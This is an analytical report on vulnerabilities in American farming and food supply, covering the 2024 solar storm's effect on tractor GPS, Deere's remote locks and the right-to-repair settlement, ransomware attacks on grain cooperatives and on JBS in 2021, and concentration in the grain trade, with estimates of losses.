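Many farmers stopped planting. "All the tractors are sitting at the ends of the field right now," the Nebraska farmer Kevin Kenney said in 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*. Others steered by hand and accepted crooked rows, without working automatic row shut-offs. Michelle O'Connor, who grows maize in Minnesota, said in MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) that she could not do this because her John Deere has no switch for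 planting manually. Some farmers spent time looking for a mechanical fault until they learned that their friends had the same problem. Government forecasters had warned airlines and electricity companies about the storm but did not know how it would affect farms.

Farmers who kept working also took a risk, because a line recorded in the wrong place stays wrong until harvest. Construction Equipment's *Solar Activity Knocks Out GPS* reported that LandMark Implement, a Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, told customers on the Saturday to turn RTK off. The dealer also described the accuracy of two of Deere's satellite-relayed corrections as "extremely compromised".

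Sources disagree about which systems held up best. Griffin and colleagues cite reports that single base stations and the free WAAS signal suffered more than subscription signals and networks of stations. GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* suggests instead that errors probably lasted longer on networks because the disturbances were so local. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* attributes the disruption to two older receivers and reports that the newest model, which tracks about 40 satellites and discards the bad signals, kept working. Deere has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, the storm affected farms differently even when they used the same brand, and replacing old receivers would help.

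### What four hours cost

News reports have put the cost of the storm at $500 million, $565 million and more than $1 billion. The two higher figures correspond to scenarios in the study by Griffin and colleagues, who did not measure any farm's losses. They calculated what a typical farm would lose and multiplied:

$$\text{loss} = \text{farms} \times \text{hours} \times \frac{\text{acres}}{\text{hour}} \times \frac{\text{bushels lost}}{\text{acre}} \times \text{price}$$

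A 16-row planter sows 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage leaves 84.8 acres unplanted. A farm that is already using every dry hour cannot make up the time, so in effect it plants those acres at the end of its season. Maize planted in the week of the storm could yield 98% of its potential, compared with 94% if planted one week later, 84% two weeks later and 74% three weeks later. In Illinois, where the average yield is 203 bushels an acre, a three-week delay reduces the yield by 48.7 bushels an acre. For 84.8 acres at $4 a bushel, the loss is about $16,500.

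MPR News reports an average loss of $17,000 per affected farm on the High Plains. The study gives almost the same figure, but for Illinois, with the larger of its two planters and the longest delay.

The number of farms is harder to pin down. About 158,000 farms in the 12 Midwestern states use satellite guidance, but nobody knows how many relied on a correction signal that failed. The study tries 25% and 75%. Its totals run from $70 million to $1.7 billion, a 24-fold range that comes from three assumptions:

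- The share of vulnerable farms changes the result threefold.
- The length of the delay, from one week to three, changes it sixfold.
- The size of the planter changes it by a third.

Klaudt (2025), in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*, reports $565 million for a scenario with 25% of farms, the larger planter and a three-week delay. The total exceeds $1 billion only with 75% of farms and the longest delay. Farm Progress (2024) published Griffin's earlier estimate of $500 million within months of the storm.

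Even the lower figures look too high given how fast farmers were planting. With 75% of farms and the larger planter, the method estimates that Illinois farmers lost the chance to plant 1.5 million acres in four hours. Official figures in the same study show that the whole state planted about 1.1 million acres that week. With 25% of farms, the estimate is still about 510,000 acres, nearly half of that week's planting. The estimates are probably too high because the method counts every farm with guidance, including those that grow little maize, and assumes that each had a planter running that Friday afternoon. Planting had also caught up with its long-term average by 26 May, which makes a three-week delay unlikely for most farms.

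The storm had little effect on the food supply. The highest estimate of the loss, 424 million bushels, is less than 5 bushels per acre of American maize, or under 3% of a normal yield. The study's estimates exclude losses in other crops, such as peanuts and sugar beet, which may be more sensitive to misplaced rows.

Since 2000, only six days in the main planting weeks have had storms about this strong. Four were in 2005, when farmers used automatic steering on less than 20% of planted acres, and the other two were in May 2024. Better forecasts would help only a little, because a farm already working at full capacity cannot plant more in the days before a storm. With a live alert, farmers would at least not waste time looking for a fault in a working machine. Experts told MPR News that farms had made no widespread upgrades as of June 2026.

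### Jamming, and the loss of one satellite

A jammer transmits noise that drowns out satellite signals, while a spoofer imitates the signals to give receivers a false position. Griffin and colleagues think that either could harm farms about as much as a solar storm. Jamming and spoofing have become common around the Baltic and the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In spring 2024, the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in the farming country of south-eastern Estonia, for a month because of interference.

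Much of the evidence on jamming comes from pilots and is a poor guide to conditions in a field. An aircraft at cruising height can pick up a ground-based jammer's signal from hundreds of kilometres away. The curve of the Earth blocks the same signal from reaching a tractor a few dozen kilometres away, and hills or woods may block it at shorter distances. A ground-based jammer is therefore unlikely to affect a whole grain belt. But it can stay on for the entire planting season, and a farm close to the border might have to plan on having no satellite guidance.

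The correction signal can fail even when the positioning satellites work. In April 2023, a fault on one Inmarsat communications satellite left GPS-guided tractors idle in Australia and New Zealand during sowing, *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported. The satellite was a single point of failure because several manufacturers sent their corrections through it. A farmer who had bought two brands of tractor to spread the risk could have lost the use of both.

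### Machines that someone else can lock

In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian soldiers had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, a local businessman it did not name, also said the thieves had found people in Russia to try to bypass the lock.

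A lock that stops a thief from using a machine can also stop its owner, if an attacker gains control of the lock or the company activates it by mistake. The theft shows that someone could disable particular machines whose location and owner they knew, but not that anyone could stop every Deere machine at once.

In 2021 a security researcher known as Sick Codes reported flaws in Deere's websites, some of which exposed information about the owners of machines. That August he told the hacking conference DEF CON that he and his colleagues had since got much further into the company's online systems. Deere replied that it had fixed the flaws, and that they had not given access to customer accounts and could not have affected machines at work in the field. In 2022 Sick Codes showed that he could take full control of the software on a Deere tractor's display.

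The 2022 method required physical access to the display, so it would not scale to thousands of farms. The 2021 findings are more worrying for the food supply because they concerned central systems that many customers use, but the researcher did not show that an attacker could reach a moving tractor through those systems. Deere has since set up a programme for outside researchers to report flaws.

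### Who may repair a tractor

For years farmers also complained that Deere's software kept them from completing some repairs themselves. A modern tractor may not work with a new electronic part until a technician has paired the two with a program, and Deere gave the full version of that program only to its authorised dealers. A farmer whose controller failed in planting week had to wait for a dealer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, eventually, five states sued Deere in 2025, accusing it of monopolising repairs. Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere called the case baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not provide them directly.

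The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools that its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. Under the proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the two sides filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, owners will be able to reset electronic locks and immobilisers for repairs, reinstall the machine's software, and update connected machines wirelessly. By 31 December 2026, Deere must also let them run diagnostics and reprogram machines offline.

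The order takes full legal force only when the judge signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. A separate settlement with farmers, worth $99 million, has a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Willie Cade, a repair campaigner, calls the farmers' settlement a bad deal. In 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, he calculates that it pays roughly $395 per farmer, less than a dealer typically charges for a call-out.

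Wider access may not make the machines safer from attack. More people will hold accounts that can change a tractor's software, and a criminal could steal any of those accounts, though the order lets Deere keep its login checks. But a farm that can reload its own software depends less on a dealer, who may have hundreds of other customers with the same fault. The offline mode matters most here, because it would let repairs continue while Deere's servers were down.

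### Could one update stop a planting season?

The maker's machines share software, so a faulty update could in principle reach every machine that accepts it. A similar failure occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

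A single fault could stop planting across the United States only if it completely disabled most of the planters or tractors at about the same time and lasted for weeks. To cause this, a criminal would need access to the systems that Deere uses to issue software or commands, and the machines would have to accept what the criminal sent. A stolen password to one farmer's account, which normally covers one farm, or even to one dealer's account would not be enough.

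Several things limit how far such a fault could spread. Figures often quoted in the repair dispute give Deere somewhat more than half of American sales of large tractors and about 60% of combine harvesters. That is a high concentration, but many machines in use are from other makers or are older Deeres that cannot receive wireless updates. A company that releases an update to a few hundred machines first can also catch an obvious fault before the rest install it, though a fault that appears only on a certain date, or only when the planter is running, could get past that check.

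The planting window is short, but it lasts longer than most software failures. Farmers in the 12 Midwestern states plant most of their maize over about four weeks, on average from late April to late May. The yield figures that Griffin and colleagues use allow a rough test. Suppose a farm plants a quarter of its maize in each of the four weeks to 26 May, and its planter stops for one or two weeks from 6 May.

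| Planting stops for | Potential yield of each quarter | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 98%, 98%, 94%, 84% | 93.5% | none |
| One week | 98%, 94%, 84%, 74% | 87.5% | 6% |
| Two weeks | 98%, 84%, 74%, 56% | 78% | 17% |

If every planter in the country stopped for two weeks, the loss would be slightly larger than the 15% lost to the 1970 blight. A fault affecting half the acreage would cause a national loss of about 3% if it lasted one week and 8% if it lasted two. These figures are rough, because the yields come from the eastern maize belt and the calculation assumes that nobody borrows a neighbour's planter, works through the night, or switches to soybeans. Such measures would reduce the damage more if the fault affected only one brand, because neighbours with other brands would still have working machines.

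The usual claim is therefore too strong. American farmers could lose a week of planting to a bad update, which would be expensive for them but would leave few, if any, store shelves empty. They would lose the season only if nobody could repair the fault for most of a month.

The speed of repair therefore matters more than the initial number of machines. Suppose half of the 158,000 Midwestern farms with guidance needed a visit, and 2,000 technicians could each visit five farms a day. (Both technician figures are invented for the arithmetic.) The work would take about eight days. If most owners could reload the software themselves, it might take one or two.

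Driverless machines will make farms less dependent on satellites and more dependent on the machines' maker. Deere introduced a driverless tractor for tillage in 2022 and a second version of the system, with 16 cameras, in 2025. It hopes to automate the whole maize and soybean season by 2030, but in 2026 planting is still mostly done with someone in the cab. Griffin, quoted in *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers*, expects the next generation of machines to steer partly by machine vision, to make them less vulnerable to GPS outages. Such a tractor would cope better with a solar storm or a jammer, but it would rely more on its maker's software. If that software failed, a farm that had stopped employing drivers would have no one to put in the cab.

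## Ransomware at grain cooperatives in 2021 and the concentration of the grain trade

During the 2021 harvest, ransomware hit six grain cooperatives in three weeks. Cooperatives, which belong to the farmers who use them, own many of the grain elevators in the American Midwest. An elevator is a group of storage towers with its own scales and dryers. It may serve a hundred farms or more, all of which need it in the same few weeks of autumn, so a failure there can affect many more farms than faulty software in one tractor. Grain for export goes from elevators like these to a small number of trading companies, which own many of the ports that ship it abroad.

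### What a cooperative does at harvest

A lorry full of maize drives onto a scale. A worker tests a sample for moisture and damage, the driver tips the load into a pit, and the empty lorry is weighed again. Conveyors carry the grain to a dryer and then a storage bin. Maize keeps through the winter at about 15% moisture but often arrives wetter, and a wet heap soon heats up and goes mouldy.

The cooperative wants to pay for grain and not for water, so it converts each load to its dry equivalent. With moisture *M* in per cent,

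$$\text{dry bushels} = \text{wet bushels} \times \frac{100 - M}{85}$$

A load of 1,000 bushels at 20% moisture counts as 941. If someone misreads the moisture by one percentage point, the farmer or the cooperative loses about 12 bushels. Software normally takes the readings from the scale and the moisture tester, calculates the adjusted quantity, prints a ticket and adds the load to the farmer's account.

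Those accounts hold a lot of money because many farmers take payment months after delivery. At the end of August 2021, Crystal Valley Cooperative in Minnesota owed farmers $21.6 million for grain it had already taken, according to its annual report (Crystal Valley Cooperative, 2021). Some farmers had postponed payment, and others had delivered grain without fixing a price. A cooperative that lost these records would still have the grain but could not easily work out what it owed each farmer.

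Most cooperatives also sell fuel, seed and fertiliser, and many mix animal feed. In a modern feed mill, software weighs out each ingredient and schedules the deliveries. A computer outage is more urgent for feed than for stored grain, because dry grain keeps during the repair but a pig barn usually has only a few days of feed.

### The attack on NEW Cooperative

NEW Cooperative, based in Fort Dodge, Iowa, had sales of $1.1 billion in its 2020 financial year, according to The Messenger's *Cooper’s big break* (2021). On the weekend of 18–19 September 2021, a criminal group called BlackMatter locked the cooperative's files and demanded $5.9 million. The group also said it had copied 1,000 gigabytes of data and would publish it the following Saturday if NEW did not pay.

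NEW took its systems offline to stop the infection from spreading. *NEW Coop victim of cyberattack* (Bajak, 2021) reported, citing a person close to the business, that by Monday the cooperative had found other ways to receive grain and distribute feed. The timing was bad because harvest was about to begin, with a grain broker quoted in The Gazette expecting many farmers to start their combines that week.

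NEW has never published a date for its full recovery. SOILMAP, its service for planning fertiliser use, still appeared to be down on Thursday 23 September. *Cyber Defense for Farms* (2025), a blog post from the office of Rep. Nunn, a congressman, describes an operation that was offline "for days" and went back to faxes and handwritten tickets. Nunn was promoting a farm cybersecurity bill at the time, but his account fits the reports from that week. NEW did not say whether it paid the ransom.

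#### Did 40% of American grain depend on it?

BlackMatter had promised on its website not to attack critical infrastructure. The Record's *Ransomware attacks on grain coops may just be the start* (2021) published a negotiation in which someone who appeared to represent NEW tried to hold the group to this promise. The negotiator wrote that "about 40% of grain production runs on our software", that the feed schedules of 11 million animals relied on it, and that the supply chain would break very soon. BlackMatter disagreed that NEW was critical.

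The 40% figure changed as others repeated it. In an October 2021 letter to the Department of Homeland Security, Iowa's two senators said that NEW controlled 40% of the country's grain distribution (Office of Sen. Ernst, 2021). By 2025, Nunn's office was saying that NEW moved 40% of Iowa's soybeans and 20% of its maize.

The senators' version is impossible. American elevators and other commercial sites could store 11.8 billion bushels in December 2022, according to World Grain, and 40% of that is 4.7 billion. That is more than ten times the 444 million bushels of US storage that the encyclopedia article *Grain major* lists for ADM, one of the world's largest grain traders. NEW's sales were also too small. Even if all $1.1 billion had come from maize at $3.50 a bushel, NEW would have sold 314 million bushels, or roughly 2% of an American maize crop.

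Nunn's version is lower but still looks too high. It would come to about 750 million bushels in a year like 2021, when AgState, another large Iowa cooperative, handled its own record of 140 million (AgState, 2022).

The number probably comes from the share of Iowa farmland on which farmers use NEW's software. In Farm News' *New Coop 50th Anniversary* (2023), NEW's chief executive, Dan Dix, said that farmers used it on 12 million acres, "including 40% of the acres in Iowa". This is plausible, since Iowa grows maize and soybeans on about 23 million acres. But 12 million acres is only about 5% of the land that American farmers plant with maize, soybeans and wheat. The software helps farmers decide how much fertiliser to apply to each part of a field, so losing it in September is a nuisance but doesn't stop combines from harvesting the crop.

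The figure of 11 million animals is easier to believe. Dix said in 2023 that NEW made 2 million tons of feed a year. At typical rations, that would feed about 2 million pigs at a time, or 1.5 million pigs and 9.5 million laying hens. The figure is therefore plausible if most of the animals were poultry. However, NEW may have made less feed in 2021, when it had just opened another mill.

The negotiator had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and seems to have done so about the grain. The real danger was an interruption to the feed supply. Two million tons of feed a year is about 5,500 tons a day, or some 220 lorry loads, each of which has to take the right mixture to the right barn. NEW also had only about half a dozen feed customers, all presumably very large, so a stopped mill would have affected a great many animals.

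### Crystal Valley, where the feed mills stopped

More is known about the effects of the attack on Crystal Valley, because its managers talked about it afterwards. The cooperative had eight elevators that could hold about 25 million bushels, according to Flammini's *Hackers target another U.S. grain co-op*. Its IT manager noticed on Sunday 19 September that the usual morning updates had not arrived. Later that day, ransom messages appeared on screens at many of its 16 locations.

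Crystal Valley's managers never opened the ransom instructions, so they never learned how much the attackers were demanding. In *What you can learn from one co-op's ransomware attack* (2022), an article from CHS, a larger cooperative that supplies Crystal Valley, they describe going without their networks and data for weeks. Workers recorded lorry weights and moisture readings by hand, which caused long delays. They also wrote fuel delivery tickets and took paper instructions to the drivers who carried fertiliser to the fields. Cybersecurity Dive (2021) reported that Crystal Valley was nevertheless taking grain at every elevator within the week.

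The feed mills had no such fallback and shut down for about ten days. Six neighbouring cooperatives and six other local companies made and delivered feed in their place. Staff covered the office walls with poster-sized notes to track how many tons of feed each farm needed, which mill was making it, and whose lorry would collect it.

In KIWA Radio's *Impact of New Co-op Ransomware Attack May Be Lost Confidence*, Doug Jacobson, a professor of computer engineering at Iowa State University, argued that a cooperative can go back to pen and paper more easily than a hospital can, and that the food system is less interconnected than the power grid. His first point held for Crystal Valley's elevators but not for its feed mills. His second point explains why the animals kept eating, since Crystal Valley relied on spare capacity at neighbours' mills that were still running. It would have been in much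 more trouble if the same attack had stopped those mills too.

Crystal Valley had nearly finished installing a $115,000 disaster recovery server when it was attacked, and expected the server to be ready eleven days later, on 30 September. The intruders probably got in through an old server that staff had used to move the email system years earlier and then forgotten.

The attack did little visible harm to Crystal Valley's finances. Crystal Valley Cooperative (2022) reported a surplus of $5.2 million on sales of $576 million for the year to August 2022, and its operating surplus rose from $1.7 million to $3.1 million. The new security measures cost about $200,000. The accounts do not include what farmers lost while they waited in line.

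### Why attack at harvest?

The FBI's *Ransomware Attacks on Agricultural Cooperatives Potentially Timed to Critical Seasons* (2022), an April warning to the industry, reported six attacks on grain cooperatives between 15 September and 6 October 2021. Some victims had to halt production completely, while others lost only functions such as email. Two more cases early in 2022 could have disrupted supplies of seed and fertiliser before planting. In one, a feed-milling company stopped the intruders before they could encrypt anything.

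According to the FBI, criminals may expect a cooperative to pay quickly when its work cannot wait. An invented example shows how much the season matters. Suppose an elevator can process 20 lorries an hour with its computers and 12 by hand. In January, when two lorries arrive an hour, hardly anyone notices the difference. At harvest, when 16 arrive an hour, working by hand makes the line grow by four an hour, so 40 lorries are waiting after a ten-hour day. Farmers then have to stop their combines because they have nowhere to put the grain.

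It is unclear whether the attackers deliberately chose the harvest season. The FBI wrote only that the attacks were "potentially timed" to it, and did not publish the number of cooperatives attacked in other months, so outsiders cannot check whether six cooperatives during harvest was unusual. The attackers used at least five kinds of ransomware, which makes a single coordinated campaign unlikely. Several groups may have independently chosen harvest, or some may have attacked whenever they found a way in. Whatever the attackers intended, harvest leaves every cooperative in the region short of time at once, so neighbours have less capacity to lend.

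The same notice describes a less well-known case that raises more concern about correlated failure. In July 2021, ransomware infected a company that sells business management software and spread to some of its clients, including several agricultural cooperatives. The attacker demanded $30 million. The cooperatives had separate owners, elevators and staff, but they shared a software supplier. If their feed mills had all stopped in the same week, a rescue like the one in Minnesota might have failed.

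Mergers can also introduce security problems. CHS (2022) describes a cooperative with 17 facilities that connected a newly acquired site to its network without knowing that the site had previously been hit by ransomware. Its managers believe that the criminals came back through that site's server. Such mergers are common. Dix told Farm News that only 12% of the 340 farmer-owned cooperatives Iowa had in the early 1950s remained, which is about 40. A large cooperative can afford better security staff than a small one, but if it fails, it needs far more help from its neighbours. A dozen local firms could cover for Crystal Valley's mills, but they probably could not have supplied NEW with 5,500 tons of feed a day.

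### How much do the big traders control?

Much of Iowa's maize goes to local livestock and ethanol plants. A cooperative that sells for export usually deals with one of the large trading companies, which buy grain in one country, ship it, and often crush or mill it in another. The four best-known are ADM, Bunge, Cargill and Louis Dreyfus, which people in the trade call ABCD. China's state-owned COFCO has since become a fifth major trader.

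OFI Magazine, a trade publication on oils and fats, puts the four companies' share of world trade in grain and oilseeds at around 90%, but gives no method for the figure. Oxfam published a figure as high as 90% in 2012, before COFCO had built most of its international business, so OFI's figure may be out of date.

Exact shares are not available, partly because Cargill is a private company, but a rough check is possible. About 700 million tonnes of grain and oilseeds cross a border each year. Farm Policy News (2025) reports that Viterra, a trader outside the four, handled 102 million tonnes of commodities in 2022. COFCO's international arm handles roughly 120 million. Even if only half of their combined volume was export grain, the four would have at most 84% of the trade, and less once other exporters are counted. Those exporters include the local firms that took over in Russia, the largest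 wheat exporter, when Cargill, Louis Dreyfus and Viterra stopped exporting grain from there in 2023.

The same method gives an upper limit on each company's share. Bunge and Viterra together market more than 230 million tonnes, equal to about a third of world trade. COFCO's volume equals about a sixth, and Louis Dreyfus's, around 80 million tonnes, equals about a ninth. The true shares are lower, because these totals include grain that is never exported, vegetable oil and meal, and because traders sell cargoes to one another. ADM and Cargill do not publish comparable totals, though both are certainly among the largest traders. The trade is concentrated, but less so than the 90% figure suggests.

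Bunge completed its purchase of Viterra on 2 July 2025. The merged company has 55 port terminals, 125 crushing and refining plants and more than 350 grain storage sites. The change is greatest in Canada, where Viterra was the largest grain handler, with more than 80 facilities (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). According to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the country's Competition Bureau reviewed the effect on competition, while the transport ministry examined transport and supply chains. The government approved the merger on condition that Bunge sell six elevators in western Canada and accept limits on its influence over G3, a rival in which it owns a stake. These conditions protect farmers' access to competing bids for their wheat, but do less to protect them if a fault at head office shuts down their local elevator.

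### Routes that every trader shares

In 2017 the London think tank Chatham House identified 14 bottlenecks critical to world food trade. About a fifth of wheat exports passed through the Turkish Straits, the only shipping route out of the Black Sea, and more than a quarter of soybean exports through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia. Some bottlenecks are on land. Western Canada's grain reaches the ports almost entirely on two railways, and both locked out their workers on the same day in August 2024. The government ordered arbitration within hours, and trains resumed within days.

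More than half of American maize and soybean exports travel down the Mississippi to terminals near New Orleans. Barges carry the grain, and a towboat pushes many of them lashed together. In October 2022, during the harvest, drought brought the river at Memphis to a record low. Operators who had been moving up to 40 barges at a time had to manage with 25, and they loaded each one more lightly so that it would float higher. A barge normally carries about 50,000 bushels of soybeans and loses some 7,000 for every foot of depth that it gives up. If each barge gave up two feet, one towboat moved

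$$\frac{25}{40} \times \frac{36{,}000}{50{,}000} = 45\%$$

of its usual load. The price of barge transport from St. Louis passed $100 a ton, roughly three times that of a year earlier. Elevators along the river paid farmers less for their grain, and some cargoes sailed late. Low water came back in each of the next three autumns, including 2025.

Several of the big traders own terminals on the lower Mississippi, and in a dry October their barges wait in the same shallow water.

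### Do large traders make supply safer?

The argument for large grain traders is that a company with elevators and ports in several countries can replace a cargo from one country with a cargo from another, while a small exporter in Iowa has only Iowa's grain to sell. Many large contracts let the seller choose where the grain comes from.

A tariff dispute tested this idea in 2025, when China stopped buying soybeans from the United States, its second-largest supplier. Chinese customs recorded no American soybeans in September, compared with 1.7 million tonnes a year earlier. China's soybean crushers kept working, and total imports that month were still almost 12.9 million tonnes, close to a record, with about 85% coming from Brazil.

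The test was easy in some respects. Brazil had just had a very large harvest, buyers had months of warning, and the American beans were still available to other customers. The test also shows that the market can reroute supplies, but not that only giant traders can do it, since COFCO and other Chinese buyers arranged part of the switch themselves. The rerouting protected Chinese consumers, while American farmers were left looking for buyers. When several countries restrict exports at once, as in the 2008 rice crisis, traders have much less to reroute, and importers need their own reserves.

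On the other hand, a company with 55 port terminals could lose all of them to one software fault. No large grain trader is known to have suffered this. The closest evidence comes from Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line, which lost most of its computers to the malicious software NotPetya in June 2017. NotPetya spread through a Ukrainian accounting program. Maersk took ten days to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman later said that volume fell by only 20% during that time because staff did so much of the work by hand.

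A ten-day drop to 80% of normal volume would be bearable for grain, which keeps for months and spends weeks at sea anyway. If the merged Bunge lost a fifth of its volume for ten days, about 1.3 million tonnes would arrive late, or less than 0.2% of a year's world trade. Even a complete ten-day stop would delay only about 6 million tonnes, and most importers have enough grain in store to wait. A blocked strait or a dry river is harder to work around, because it holds up every company's grain and can't be fixed by restoring computer systems.

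The danger from a failed trader is therefore mostly local. A Canadian farmer with one elevator within reach, or a feed mill that buys all its soybean meal from one crushing plant, could be in trouble within days while the world market hardly moved. It matters a good deal to them whether Bunge keeps Viterra's systems running separately or moves everything onto its own. Separate systems cost more to maintain, and companies often merge partly to save money on duplicated work.

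## The 2021 ransomware attack on the meatpacker JBS

JBS, a Brazilian company and the world's largest meatpacker, used shared computer systems for its plants in several countries when ransomware struck on 30 May 2021. Plants stopped in the United States, Canada and Australia, and all were running again by 3 June. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes the number of cattle killed each day, which allows a fairly close estimate of how much the attack reduced the American beef supply.

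### From Sunday to Thursday

On Sunday 30 May, JBS's American arm discovered that attackers had got into some of the servers that supported its North American and Australian systems. JBS USA (2021) announced the next day that it had suspended every affected system and that its backup servers were unharmed. In a later statement, JBS USA said it had voluntarily shut down all of its systems to stop the infection from spreading. The plants may therefore have stopped mainly because the company switched off computers they needed, rather than because the ransomware had reached their machinery. BTW Media points out that JBS has never published how the attackers got in, which programs they locked or in what order it restored them, so outsiders can't be sure.

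On Monday JBS cancelled all beef and lamb slaughter in Australia. *The latest cyber attack victim is the world's largest meat supplier* (Batista and Gross, 2021) reports that its plant at Brooks, Alberta, which kills about 4,200 cattle a day and has more than a quarter of Canada's capacity, lost two shifts. Most American slaughterhouses were already closed that day for Memorial Day. On Tuesday nine of JBS's US plants stayed shut. Pork Business' *U.S. Cattle Slaughter Drops 27,000 Head* reports that JBS's five largest American beef plants, which handle 22,500 cattle a day, had all stopped. USDA asked rival packers to take extra animals where they could. By the end of Tuesday the Brooks plant was working again, and JBS had shipped meat from nearly all its American sites.

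On Wednesday the FBI attributed the attack to REvil, a criminal group also called Sodinokibi, in a statement reprinted by the local news site RiverBender. The White House had already said that the criminals were probably based in Russia. On Thursday JBS declared all its plants fully operational, sooner than some meat buyers and analysts had expected (Polansek, 2021).

Six days later JBS USA (2021) confirmed that it had paid a ransom worth $11 million. The company said that the vast majority of its plants were already running when it paid, so the backups probably did much more for the meat supply than the ransom did. It said it paid to avoid unforeseen problems and to make sure that the attackers had taken no data. A payment cannot guarantee either, since the criminals could keep a copy of anything they had stolen.

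### How much beef was lost?

JBS put its loss at less than one day's production. Other accounts of the same week say US cattle slaughter fell by 14.5% or 22%. Mitchell, in *JBS Cyber Attack and Cattle Slaughter Update*, explains that the first figure is for the whole week and the second for Tuesday alone, both compared with the week before.

Mitchell was using USDA's early estimates. The final counts, which the leather-trade site behind Leatherbiz's *Actual Slaughter Under Federal Inspection* (2021) reprints, differ slightly.

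| Cattle killed in the US | Week to 29 May | Week to 5 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (holiday on 31 May) | 117,085 | 3,472 | −113,613 |
| Tuesday | 121,551 | 95,180 | −26,371 |
| Wednesday | 120,565 | 108,435 | −12,130 |
| Thursday | 120,838 | 118,676 | −2,162 |
| Friday | 117,307 | 119,517 | +2,210 |
| Saturday | 32,667 | 98,852 | +66,185 |
| Week | 630,013 | 544,132 | −85,881 |

US cattle slaughter fell 13.6% for the week in the final figures, mostly for reasons unrelated to JBS. Memorial Day reduced Monday's slaughter by more than the total decline for the week, and packers made up much of that loss on Saturday, as they usually do after the holiday. The attack's effect was visible on Tuesday and Wednesday, when US packers slaughtered about 38,500 fewer cattle than on the same days a week earlier.

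Slaughter was also higher in earlier Memorial Day weeks. USDA Economic Research Service's *Livestock, Dairy, and Poultry Outlook* (2021) lists 584,700 cattle slaughtered in that week in 2018 and 588,100 in 2019, 41,000 to 44,000 more than in the week of the attack. (The 2020 figure was lower, but the pandemic was still slowing the plants.) Tuesday slaughter was close to normal in both 2018 and 2019, so the holiday cannot explain the low Tuesday slaughter in 2021.

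JBS has about 23% of US cattle slaughter capacity, or about 27,600 of the roughly 120,000 cattle slaughtered on a normal weekday. On Tuesday, national slaughter fell by almost exactly that number. The loss over the two days was about 1.4 days of JBS's US beef production, or more if rivals slaughtered some of its cattle. The company's figure of less than one day of lost production could still be right, because it covers both JBS USA and the chicken company Pilgrim's, including pork and poultry plants that restarted early and operations in Mexico and Britain that never stopped.

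JBS also promised to make up the lost production by the end of the following week. National cattle figures show no such recovery. Leatherbiz lists 670,297 cattle slaughtered in the week to 12 June, slightly fewer than the 672,197 in the ordinary week to 22 May, and the week after that was lower still. JBS may have caught up while other packers slowed down, but USDA's totals do not separate companies. Pork production appears to have recovered more. The country killed about 126,000 fewer pigs on the Tuesday and Wednesday of the attack than a week earlier, then 94,000 more over the next two weeks than it would have at the pace of the week to 22 May.

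At an average carcass weight of 822 pounds, 38,500 cattle yield about 32 million pounds of beef, less than half of what the United States produces on an average day. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, says the attack caused a shortage of meat in the United States and other countries. That overstates the effect on American beef. Some buyers surely had late deliveries, but cold stores, lorries and shops always hold more than half a day's beef. An Australian analyst told Batista and Gross that a week offline would probably be a minor problem, but that anything longer would disrupt supply chains.

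### What happened to prices

Cattle futures, contracts to trade cattle at an agreed price on a later date, fell sharply on the Tuesday, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *U.S. livestock* (2021). Glynn Tonsor, a livestock economist at Kansas State University, told Pork Business that he could not attribute the whole fall to JBS, because maize prices had risen over the long weekend. Higher maize prices make cattle more expensive to fatten, so feedlots pay less for young animals. Futures fell again on Friday, when every JBS plant was open, and traders again pointed to the cost of feed.

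Wholesale Choice-grade beef cost $338.56 per hundred pounds in the week to 4 June, $40 more than a year earlier. Demand was strong that spring, so the attack explains at most part of the difference. Its effect on cattle and beef prices is hard to isolate because only two days of slaughter were lost and maize prices were moving at the same time. USDA's forecasters do not seem to have expected a lasting effect, since in mid-June they raised their forecasts for both cattle prices and the year's beef production.

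### Why farmers and shoppers both lose

When a meatpacking plant stops, the animals due for slaughter keep growing until they are too big for the plant's equipment or the buyer's specification. Wheat, by contrast, can stay in the farmer's silo when a bakery stops. Feedlots can hold cattle for a few days or perhaps two weeks, but the animals need extra feed. Pigs are harder to hold because the next batch of piglets needs the barn.

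When a plant stops, the remaining plants therefore have more cattle than they can slaughter and produce too little beef to meet demand. Cattle prices fall and beef prices rise, which widens what economists call the price spread, the gap between the two.

Ma and Lusk (2021), in *Concentration and Resilience in the U.S. Meat Supply Chains*, built a model of American beef packing that puts numbers on this. If the industry loses a share *s* of its output, then roughly

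$$\text{beef price rises by } \frac{s}{\eta}, \qquad \text{cattle price falls by } \frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where η measures how strongly shoppers respond to the price of beef and ε how strongly farmers respond to the price of cattle. They set η at 1.94 and ε at 1, so a 10% loss of output raises the retail price by about 5% and lowers the cattle price by 10%. Farmers may in fact do much worse. Published estimates of ε are nearer 0.2, which would make the same loss halve the price of cattle. Ma and Lusk chose the higher value because a low one can push the price below zero in a severe shutdown, so that farmers would have to pay to have animals taken away. They note that reality came close to this in 2020, when some producers had to kill pigs they could not sell for slaughter.

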